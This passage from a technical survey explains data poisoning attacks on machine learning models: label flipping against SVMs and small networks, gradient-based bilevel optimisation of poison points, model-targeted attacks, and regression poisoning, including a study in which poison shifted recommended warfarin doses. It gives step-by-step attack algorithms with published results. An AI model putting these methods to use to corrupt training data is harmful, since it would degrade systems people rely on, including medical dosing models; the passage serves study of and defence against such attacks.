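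The success of label flipping against RBF SVMs was a surprise, because earlier theorists had recommended bounded kernels as protection against corrupted data. The RBF kernel never exceeds 1, so an attacker gains nothing from making a planted example's feature values enormous, as he would against a linear SVM, where the dot product has no upper limit. But flipping labels leaves the features unchanged, so the bound doesn't limit this attack. The curved boundary may even help the attacker, since a few well-placed flips can bend part of it, while a straight boundary can only move or turn as a whole.

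Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested some of the same attacks independently. They used six datasets with 364 to 1,500 training examples, including images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and simulated radio traffic (OMNeT). They flipped between 0% and 30% of the labels and averaged the error over all these rates. The figures for an SVM without a defence were:

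| Dataset | Random | Nearest | Furthest | alfa | alfa-tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Acoustic | 27.8% | 26.8% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 43.9% |
| Ijcnn1 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Seismic | 25.5% | 20.7% | 33.2% | 30.9% | 33.9% |
| Splice | 24.8% | 22.8% | 31.6% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| OMNeT | 29.2% | 30.6% | 36.8% | 41.2% | 42.8% |

Furthest-first flips did more damage than alfa on three of the six datasets, although Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had found them rather ineffective against RBF SVMs. An attacker may therefore not need an elaborate algorithm, since furthest-first only requires training one SVM and sorting a list. Random flips also did more harm on some data than the 2012 experiment suggests. At a 30% flip rate, the error stayed near 1% on MNIST but rose by 16 percentage points on Ijcnn1 and 18 on Splice. Weerasinghe and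 colleagues did not test alfa-cr or correlated clusters, and they note that the attacks they ran would take too long on larger datasets.

These SVM experiments assume a white-box attacker, but there is some evidence that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Zhao and co-authors in which label flips chosen by gradient ascent worked against black-box linear models, including logistic regression.

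Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also count every flip equally towards the attacker's limit. In practice, a human reviewer can spot an obvious advertisement marked as legitimate more easily than a mislabelled borderline email, and furthest-first flipping picks the obvious examples.

### Neural networks and tabular data

Neural networks have some natural tolerance of random label noise. A network usually trains on the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the network's probability for each class matches how often that label occurs among similar inputs. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the best output is 90% for the correct class, so the predicted class doesn't change. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong.

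This tolerance has two limits. A network with enough parameters can memorise individual wrong labels and then misclassify inputs close to them. An attacker can also concentrate label flips on one kind of input, as with the payment reminders under nasty noise.

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, compared random and chosen flips on ten tabular datasets with 455 to 1,600 training examples. Their network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, test accuracy fell by 0.98 percentage points on average and by 3.5 at most.

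Their own attack, Falfa, uses alfa's objective with cross-entropy in place of the hinge loss. With two classes, this makes the objective linear in the labels. Falfa starts with random flips, retrains the network and compares its outputs with those of the clean network. If the retrained network gives an example a higher probability of class 1 than the clean one did, labelling that example 1 helps the attacker. Falfa then uses a linear programme to choose the flips with the largest gains within the budget, and repeats these steps until the labels stop changing, which takes two rounds on average.

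At the same 10% rate, Falfa lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points and alfa by 7.4, but the results varied widely between datasets. On Phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, Falfa lowered accuracy by 11.6 points and alfa by 6.8. On Yeast, a dataset of proteins, the figures were 2.3 and 10.4. Chang and colleagues apparently ran alfa against an SVM and Falfa against the network, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm chooses better flips. Falfa's clearer advantage is speed. On its slowest dataset it took 22 seconds, compared with 406 for alfa, although on another dataset the times were close, at 5 and 7 seconds.

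Both averages are below one percentage point of error per percentage point of poisoned data, and far below the 50% error that alfa caused at the same poisoning rate in 2012. Chosen flips still did more than seven times as much damage as random ones.

Chang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the training data. Random flips lowered training and test accuracy at a similar rate. The results differed when the attacker chose which labels to flip on a hard dataset such as Yeast, where the clean models scored only 66% on the test set. Test accuracy had little room to fall, but training accuracy rose as the attacker flipped more labels. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would conclude that the task was easy. The experiments cover only two-class problems, small datasets and one small network.

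*BadLabel* (2023), by contrast, deals with deep networks and many classes, a common setting for developers of methods for learning from noisy labels. It uses chosen flips to test those methods. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer may notice the flips from unusual test errors, but only after paying to train a deep network.

### New flips at every epoch

The attacks so far fix the poisoned labels before training starts. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an attacker who can choose which labels to flip anew at every epoch, or pass through the data. Several workers supply data to a central server that trains a logistic regression model. One malicious worker sees the current model and all the data, receives a random share k of the examples, and may flip the labels of a fraction b of them. The attacker can therefore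 flip at most k × b of all the labels, which is 1% when k and b are both 10%.

Logistic regression makes the effect of a flip easy to calculate. With labels of 0 and 1, the gradient of the loss is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that example i has label 1. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient, so changing a label from 0 to 1 adds xᵢ/N to the update, whatever the model predicts. The attacker computes the update that honest data would give and takes its dot product with each xᵢ. A negative value means that label 1 works against the honest update, and a positive value means that label 0 does. He uses his budget on the flips with the largest effect. This greedy rule aims for the most harmful choice at the current step, but El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi don't claim that it is the best plan for a whole training run.

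They tested the attack on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, over 200 epochs and six runs. In two-class tasks, a budget of 0.1% lowered accuracy by about 6%, and budgets of up to 25% could reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. With ten classes, a budget of 5% lowered accuracy by 10 to 19%. For the same total budget, access to more examples helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger fraction of them, because the attacker could choose from a wider range of examples.

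The attacker gets a fresh 0.1% budget at every epoch, so the figure is not a poison rate in the usual sense. In the task with 5,000 training images of aeroplanes and cars, this allows five flips per epoch and up to 1,000 over the whole run. The attacker chooses each flip in response to the model's current state, which someone who corrupts a dataset once, before training, cannot do.

The SVM attacks had already shown that label flips alone, under a strict budget, can amount to an availability attack. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi present their study, which came more than ten years later, as the first to show this. They add an attacker who adapts during training. They report no figures for random flips under the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the choice of which labels to flip. They argue that the method should carry over to neural networks, whose last layer works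 like logistic regression, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test servers that combine the workers' contributions more robustly than by averaging.

### Random flips in other classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 100). They trained each on 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing, and tested it on 2,000 clean images. The attacker gave randomly selected training images a random wrong label. The last three columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at each poison rate:

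| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

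The random forest lost hardly any accuracy, probably because a wrong label affects only small parts of individual trees and the other trees outvote the affected ones. Its losses are too small to distinguish from chance with 2,000 test images and a single run per setting. Chance may also explain why the linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST at 20% than at 10%. Khan and Abusaqer tested only random flips, so their results don't show whether a random forest would withstand flips chosen to harm it.

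Label flipping can also affect models that don't train on the poisoned data. Developers pretrain a tabular foundation model once, then give it labelled rows from a new table as context to get predictions. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, gave two such models 2,000 rows of network traffic, half of them malicious, and relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign. At a flip rate of 10%, both models still classified over 99% of the test rows correctly. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 scored 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 7 points across five trials. The description of the attack doesn't make clear whether these rates are percentages of all rows or only of the malicious ones. If they are percentages of the malicious rows, 5% and 10% of all rows were flipped. The researchers did not choose the rows to maximise the damage. The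 results give only overall accuracy, not how many attacks the models missed, which is the error these flips would be expected to increase most.

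## Bilevel optimisation of poison points against support vector machines, from 2012

A label-flipping attacker can only change the labels of examples already in the training set. An attacker who adds examples can also choose their features, and a feature such as the brightness of a pixel can take any value in a range. The attacker can't try every possible image, but can start from one and use calculus to find small changes that make it more harmful. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this method against the SVM in their 2012 paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

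### The two-level problem

Let x_c be the features of one poison example and y_c its label, which the attacker fixes in advance. D_tr is the clean training data, and D_val is clean validation data on which the attacker measures the damage. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, write the attack as

maximise over x_c: L(D_val, θ*)

subject to: θ* minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, θ) over θ

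and: x_lb ≤ x_c ≤ x_ub

The first line is the outer level, where the attacker looks for the poison that gives the trained model the largest loss L on clean data. The second line is the inner level, where the developer trains the model as usual, with the usual objective ℒ, on a dataset that includes the poison. The last line keeps each feature within its permitted range, for example between 0 and 1 for a pixel.

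The poison point x_c affects the attacker's objective, the validation loss, only through the trained parameters θ*, so the attacker has to work out how θ* changes as x_c moves.

### The attack step by step

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov use the hinge loss on the validation data as the attacker's objective. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from the class to be damaged and give the copy the opposite label.
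3. Retrain the SVM with the copy included. An incremental method updates the previous solution, which is much faster than starting again.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the copy's features. This is the direction in which a small move raises the loss fastest.
5. Move the copy a small, fixed distance in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss hardly rises any more.

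The copy must start well on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label. If it starts too close to the class given by that label, it may stop being a support vector, which makes its gradient zero and stops the search. The attacker optimises multiple poison examples one at a time.

### How the SVM responds to a moving point

The attacker could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each feature in turn and retraining after each change. For an MNIST image, that takes 784 retrainings per small step. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov avoid this by using the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy.

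The weights of a linear SVM are a sum over the training examples, w = Σ αⱼyⱼxⱼ, in which αⱼ is the influence of example j. No αⱼ can exceed C, a setting that fixes the price of hinge loss relative to a wide margin. A large C means weak regularisation, that is, a small penalty on large weights. At the optimum, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions sort the examples into three groups:

- An example beyond the margin on its own side has y f(x) > 1 and α = 0.
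- An example exactly on the margin has y f(x) = 1 and an α between 0 and C.
- An example inside the margin or on the wrong side has y f(x) < 1 and α = C.

The influences of the two classes must also balance, so Σ αⱼyⱼ = 0.

A small enough move of the poison point leaves every example in its group, as small label changes do in alfa-cr. The examples on the margin must then stay exactly on it, which gives one linear equation for each. These equations and the balance condition determine how every α and the constant b change. The attacker inverts one matrix and uses it for all 784 features. For another kernel, he only has to substitute that kernel's derivative, so he can optimise the actual image even when the boundary is curved.

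An invented example with C = 1 and two features shows the effect. The training set has two positive examples at (1, 0) and one negative example at (−1, 0), and the clean boundary is the vertical line through the origin. The attacker copies (1, 0) and labels the copy negative. He can change only its second feature, h, which starts at 0.

At h = 0, the label flip alone leaves the boundary where it was. The honest examples lie on the margin, which fixes w₁ = 1 and b = 0. The poison has α = 1 and is the only example whose second feature can differ from zero, so w₂ = −h. Moving the poison to h = 1 turns the boundary by 45 degrees. The SVM then misclassifies a positive validation example at (1, 2), because its score is 1 − 2 = −1.

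### The general formula

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the method to a broad family of learners with suitable KKT conditions. Their examples are the SVM, logistic regression and linear regression. For a smooth training objective, the optimum satisfies ∇_wℒ = 0, and this must remain true wherever the poison lies. Differentiating the condition with respect to x_c gives

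∇_x∇_wℒ + H (dw*/dx_c) = 0

If A is the attacker's validation loss, the chain rule then gives its gradient, in the form used by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*:

∇_x A = −(∇_x∇_wℒ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_w A

The symbols have these meanings:

- ∇_w A is the change in validation loss for a small change in each model parameter.
- H = ∇²_wℒ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.
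- ∇_x∇_wℒ is the change in that push when the poison's features change.

The formula has a minus sign because the parameters move to cancel the push. It requires H to be invertible, which a penalty on large weights usually ensures for convex learners.

Inverting H takes time proportional to d³ for a model with d parameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead solve the linear system Hv = ∇_w A for v, which takes much less computation and doesn't require storing H. The model must still be trained to its optimum before each step, which is impractical for large neural networks. Researchers developed a shortcut for these networks called back-gradient optimisation.

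### Why the attack finds only local maxima

Gradient ascent stops at any point where every small move lowers the loss, even if the loss is higher elsewhere. In the invented example, the loss on the validation example at (1, 2) grows until h reaches about 1.41, where the poison point reaches the margin on the negative side. As h increases further, the α required to keep the poison point on that margin shrinks, so the boundary starts to move back.

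If we add a second positive validation example at (1, −1), the loss has another peak at about h = −1.41, because moving the poison down instead of up raises the loss on this example. The validation loss is 2.8 at the upper peak and 1.4 at the lower one. An attacker who starts with h slightly below zero climbs to the lower peak and stops there.

The outer problem is generally non-convex even when the inner training problem is convex, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that finding the global optimum is strongly NP-hard. Trying several starting points improves the odds of finding a strong attack, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe.

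Biggio, Nelson and Laskov checked their method on artificial data with two features and 25 training examples per class, where they could compute the loss for each position of the poison point on a grid. Against a linear SVM, the search ended in a corner of the permitted square because the loss kept rising with distance. Against an SVM with an RBF kernel, the search found a peak of the hinge loss that was also the point of highest classification error in the area.

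### One poisoned digit

The main experiment used three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images and gave the attacker 500 validation images. In the runs they show, one poison image raised the error on the test images from 2–5% to 15–20%.

One poisoned image in 101 is a poison rate of about 1%, yet the attack raised the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. Each run began with a random label flip, which did far less harm on its own than the finished poison.

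The attack made the images look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter, and the bottom of a 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder.

The small training set probably explains much of the damage. A single poison image can't have an α above C, however many clean images there are, and more clean images would counteract it more strongly. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov added more poison images and averaged over many runs, the error grew steadily but varied widely, and they attributed the variation to the small samples. The figures for one image come from selected runs, so they are better evidence of possible damage than of typical damage.

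A later result on the same digits supports this explanation. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* criticises early experiments for using heavily reduced datasets without comparing rival attacks. In its test on 1s and 7s, the best of four newer attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 1.2% to only 3.6%, at a poison rate of 2.9%. Those attackers knew everything about the training process, so full knowledge can't account for the much larger damage in 2012. Differences in the SVM's settings may have contributed.

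Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call the attacker's knowledge of the training data "an unrealistic assumption" and suggest that a real attacker could use surrogate data instead. According to Cinà and colleagues, Demontis and co-authors found in 2019 that poison made this way can badly damage a target model similar in complexity to the surrogate model.

The attacker may find it harder to control the label, for example when a spam filter's users label the messages. He also needs a real input with the features he has computed. For an image, the features are the pixels, so he can save the result directly, but for an email he still has to write text that produces the optimal word scores.

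### Regularisation changes the result

The 2012 experiment kept the regularisation parameter C at 1. Many later studies also fixed the strength of regularisation before the attack. One was a 2015 study by Xiao and co-authors, which found that linear classifiers with built-in feature selection were very vulnerable to poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that fixing the regularisation exaggerates the damage, because a developer who tunes the model after the attack may choose a different setting.

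They let the developer choose the strength λ of the penalty on large weights, using a small set of trusted validation data. The outer level then has two players with opposite aims:

minimise over λ, maximise over the poison: A(D_val, w*)

As before, w* comes from training on the poisoned data, now with penalty λ. The attacker also knows the trusted data but can't alter it.

They tested logistic regression on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images each and poison rates from 0% to 35%. The attacks raised the error sharply both without regularisation and when the developer had tuned the regularisation strength λ on clean data and then left it fixed. A very large λ limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10.

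Tuning λ on the trusted data largely avoided this trade-off. The model was about as accurate on clean data as one without regularisation, and under heavy poisoning it did about as well as the model with the very large λ. The chosen λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues found the same pattern for photographs of dogs and fish in an earlier paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021).

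This protection depends on the trusted data. Cross-validation, a common way to tune settings, takes its validation examples from the training set, so a developer who used it would tune λ partly on poison. More trusted data didn't always help, because the attacker in these experiments could use it to compute better poison. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that strong regularisation also sometimes makes outlier detectors less effective. Because the attack finds only approximate solutions, a stronger attack might do more damage to the tuned models.

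### A cheaper way to choose the poison

Cinà and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs bilevel optimisation to poison a linear classifier. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, places poison points where one class's examples are densest and gives them another class's label. It estimates the density from a surrogate dataset by adding up bell-shaped curves centred on each example. The attacker never trains the target model and doesn't need its training data.

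The attacker also has fewer numbers to optimise, because each poison image is a weighted mixture of a few real images, called prototypes, and he adjusts only the weights. About 15 prototypes were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 784 and 3,072 pixel values.

Crowding many mislabelled points together works because they make the two classes inseparable, and a linear boundary can't curve around them. In the invented example with the tilting boundary, a single mislabelled copy of an honest point did no damage until it moved. In the tests by Cinà and colleagues, BetaPoisoning lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak.

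The difference in computing time was large. These are average times to create enough poison for a rate of 20%, with C = 1:

| Target and classes | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, MNIST 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 4.7 hours | 9 seconds |

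In a two-feature illustration, Cinà and colleagues show that the point of highest validation loss lies far from the dense region, so the result doesn't mean that dense regions are the best place for poison. The bilevel attacks reach only local maxima and place their points one at a time, so a heuristic can match them without being optimal. The training sets also had only 300 or 400 clean images. Still, an attacker who can add a lot of mislabelled data to a linear classifier's training set may not need inside knowledge or much computing power.

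### Steering towards a chosen model

Another way around the bilevel problem is to choose the poisoned model first. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes a teacher who knows which model she wants a student to learn and looks for the smallest training set that produces it. Finding that set is NP-hard in general but manageable for learners such as linear regression, logistic regression and the SVM. An attacker can use the same approach with a bad model as the target.

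Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give a simple algorithm for convex learners. The attacker picks a target model θ_p with the error rate he wants, then repeats three steps:

1. Train the current model θ_t on the clean data and all the poison so far.
2. Find the permitted example (x, y) with the largest difference ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y).
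3. Add that example to the poison.

The attack chooses an example that the target model fits well and the current model fits badly. To reduce the loss on that example, training has to move the current model towards the target. Suya and colleagues prove that, with suitable regularisation, the largest remaining difference in loss between the two models shrinks at least as fast as log T / T, where T is the number of poison examples. It shrinks faster if the target fits the clean data fairly well, so a good target makes many errors on test data without having a very high loss on the training data.

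They also prove a minimum for the amount of poison. Leaving out the regularisation terms, the number of poison examples must be at least

(L(θ_p; D_tr) − L(θ; D_tr)) / max(ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y))

for any rival model θ, where L is the total loss on the clean data. The numerator is the rival's advantage on that data, and the denominator is the most that one poison example can do to offset it. If the clean model's total loss is 600 lower than the target's, and no permitted example can favour the target by more than 3, the attacker needs at least 200 examples.

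Suya and colleagues tested linear SVMs on two datasets. One has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. The other, Dogfish, has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, described by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The clean error rates were 1.1% and 1.5%. The last column gives the proven minimum for reaching the same poisoned model:

| Dataset and intended error | Poison examples | Poison rate | Error after attack | Minimum |
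|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 5% | 1,737 | 11.8% | 5.4% | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 5,458 | 29.6% | 9.8% | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% | 6,192 | 32.3% | 14.1% | 4,904 |
| Dogfish, 10% | 32 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 15 |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 | 4.7% | 18.0% | 45 |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 | 8.6% | 28.3% | 83 |

An earlier model-targeted attack by Koh and colleagues did about as well as the new attack against these SVMs but mostly failed against logistic regression. With 181 poison examples on Dogfish, the earlier attack left accuracy at 99.5%, while the new attack lowered accuracy to 72.5%.

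The minimum means that no attack can produce these particular models with far fewer poison examples. On MNIST 1–7, even the target model with the smallest increase in error, about four percentage points, requires at least 874 poison examples, a rate of 6.3%. The proof covers only one target at a time, so an attacker might still find another model that is just as inaccurate but needs fewer poison examples.

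Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study a similar limit for an integrity attack. The limit is the smallest number of training labels that must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives one chosen input the attacker's answer. The problem is NP-complete, so their tool computes upper and lower bounds. In one case, relabelling two training images out of thousands was enough to change a prediction from 0 to 4. A single prediction may therefore be easy to change even when a general loss of accuracy would take hundreds of poison examples.

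### Why some datasets resist

The difference between MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish is part of a wider pattern. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* compares four strong attacks on seven datasets at a poison rate of 2.9%. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied enormously between datasets. Adult contains census records for predicting income, and Enron contains spam and legitimate email. The table shows the best attack against a linear SVM:

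| Dataset | Clean error | Error added, in points | Gap / spread | Gap / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns use the clean SVM's scores. "Gap" is the difference between the two classes' average scores, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. "Range" is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted poison example could have. The range is about a hundred times the gap on Enron, so a poison email can lie extremely far on the wrong side, but it is only about four times the gap on the resistant MNIST pairs.

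A short argument shows why the range matters. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a model's error rate can't exceed its average hinge loss. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed the clean model's total on the same data. If ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, this gives

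error after attack ≤ clean model's loss on clean data + ε × (1 + range)

With a clean loss of 0.05, a ratio of 3% and a range of 4, no attack can push the error above 20%. With a range of 40, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Wide separation between the classes also helps, because it lowers the clean loss.

The clean error rate is a poor predictor of vulnerability. Filtered Enron omits the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary, which reduces the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack adds as much error as before. Adult has a clean error of 21.5%, and the attack adds only 3.2 points.

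The two ratios correlate with the damage across these datasets, but this doesn't prove that they cause it. In a preliminary test on MNIST 1–7, however, varying one factor while holding the other fixed changed the vulnerability gradually. "Resistant" means only that the error rises by few percentage points. On MNIST 6–9, one of the resistant pairs, the error still increases tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.0%.

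## Poisoning regression models, from 2015

In regression, each training record has a numeric response instead of a class label, so an attacker who plants records can choose how wrong each response is. Linear regression predicts f(x) = w·x + b and usually minimises the mean squared error (MSE) on the training data. A record's contribution to the gradient of the MSE grows in proportion to its residual, the gap between its response and the prediction. Under the SVM's hinge loss, the contribution of an example that falls short of the margin doesn't depend on the size of its error.

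In an invented example, five honest records lie on the line y = x, at x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The developer fits a line through the origin, whose best slope is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

Both sums are 2.2 on the honest data, so the slope is 1 and the MSE is 0. The attacker then adds a record at (1, 0). This adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the slope falls to 2.2/3.2 = 0.6875. Every honest prediction is now 31% too low, and the MSE on the honest records is about 0.043. The features matter as much as the response, since a planted record at (0.2, 0) would lower the slope only to 0.98.

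### From malware labels to numbers

Regression attacks grew out of a study of classification. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked three methods that minimise squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

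The task was to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting 114 keywords. The models treated the labels as numbers, and the sign of the prediction gave the class. The attack used the same implicit gradient as the SVM attack and kept each planted file's label fixed. It went through the planted files repeatedly, so it could readjust the early ones after moving the later ones.

Adding 75 poisoned files to 300 clean training files (a poison rate of 20%) raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better, and random label flips did much less damage. Poison computed on surrogate data worked about as well as poison computed on the real training set.

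LASSO's choice of features became unreliable at a much lower poison rate. Xiao and colleagues compared the most heavily weighted features before and after the attack, and corrected for overlap by chance. Two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight, and LASSO's overlap was close to that level at a poison rate below 5%. Ridge's choice was more stable, perhaps because ridge spreads its weight over more features, so each planted file has less influence on which ones rank highest.

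### Choosing the response as well as the features

Jagielski and colleagues turned this into an attack on numeric prediction in 2018. Their attack was new in that it optimised a planted record's features and response together. Mei and Zhu had already covered the poisoning of linear regression in 2015, as Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) note in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, although Jagielski and colleagues describe their own work as the first on the subject.

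All features and responses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attack first copies random honest records and alters the responses in the copies. An "inverse flip" replaces the response y with 1 − y, and a "boundary flip" also rounds the result to 0 or 1. Gradient ascent then adjusts either the copies' features alone or both their features and responses.

The example with five records shows why these choices matter. Suppose the attacker copies the honest record at (0.6, 0.6):

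| Planted record | How the attacker gets there | Slope | MSE on honest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | Inverse flip only | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| (0.6, 0) | Boundary flip only | 0.86 | 0.009 |
| (1, 0.4) | Inverse flip, then move the feature | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| (1, 0) | Inverse flip, then move both | 0.69 | 0.043 |

A boundary flip followed by moving only the feature would also reach (1, 0). Joint optimisation helps mainly when the starting response isn't already at the best extreme.

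The attacker must also choose whether to maximise the penalised loss on the honest training data, as in the 2015 attack, or the MSE on a separate validation set. As a baseline, Jagielski and colleagues adapted the 2015 attack to initialise the poisoning points by inverse flipping, optimise only their features, and maximise the training loss.

### Three datasets and four models

They tested ordinary least squares (linear regression without a penalty), ridge, LASSO and the elastic net on three tasks:

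- The warfarin data come from 5,700 patients. The model predicts each patient's dose of this blood thinner from 167 features, including genetic ones.
- The loan data come from the lending platform Lending Club, and the model predicts interest rates from 89 features.
- The housing data cover 1,460 sales, and the model predicts prices from 275 features.

They used 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally between training, validation and testing, so each model had fewer than 500 honest training records. The poison rate ran from 4% to 20%. These are the test MSEs for LASSO at 20%, with a dash where the paper gives no figure:

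| Start | What moves | Objective | House prices | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse flip | Features | Training loss | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Boundary flip | Features | Training loss | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| Inverse flip | Both | Training loss | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Boundary flip | Both | Training loss | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Inverse flip | Both | Validation MSE | 0.369 | – |
| Boundary flip | Both | Validation MSE | – | 0.038 |

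The strongest attack on house prices raised the MSE to 6.83 times the baseline attack's, and the MSE had already reached 0.369 at a poison rate of 12%. The poisoned model was then worse than one that ignores the features and predicts 0.5 for every house, which would have an MSE of at most 0.25 because every response is within 0.5 of that prediction. When the objective was the training loss, optimising the response as well as the features made almost no difference. The large gain on house prices came from combining this joint optimisation with the validation objective.

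The largest rise in any experiment was to 155.7 times the clean model's MSE. This ratio depends heavily on how well the clean model fits. In the example with five records, the clean MSE is zero, so any added error would be an infinite increase. The loan data don't fit a straight line well, so the clean MSE was already high and the attacks raised it by a smaller factor. The housing data also had only a few hundred training records for 275 features, which probably made that model easier to distort.

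### A faster statistical attack

The gradient for ordinary least squares pushes a planted response away from the clean regression line. The features usually end up near the corners of the permitted range, as in the example. Jagielski and colleagues used this to design StatP, an attack that needs no gradient:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data.
2. Draw random records from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
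3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the model for its prediction, and set the response to whichever of 0 and 1 is further from it.

StatP took about a tenth of a second on the housing data, while the best optimised attack took 337 seconds against ridge and 408 against LASSO. On the loan data, StatP took about a hundredth of a second and the optimised attack on LASSO took 160 seconds. StatP generally did less damage, but against LASSO on the loan data it beat the optimised attack, which finds only a local maximum, by 11%.

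The attacks also worked with substitute training data. In most cases the resulting MSE was within about 30% of the white-box attack's. The exceptions were in the house price data, where substitute data halved the optimised attack's effect on ridge but increased its effect on LASSO by 78%.

### The warfarin study

Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots to form, so errors in the dose matter. Jagielski and colleagues compared the doses that each model recommended before and after the optimised attack, at a poison rate of 20%:

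| Share of patients | Smallest change in dose, ridge | Smallest change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

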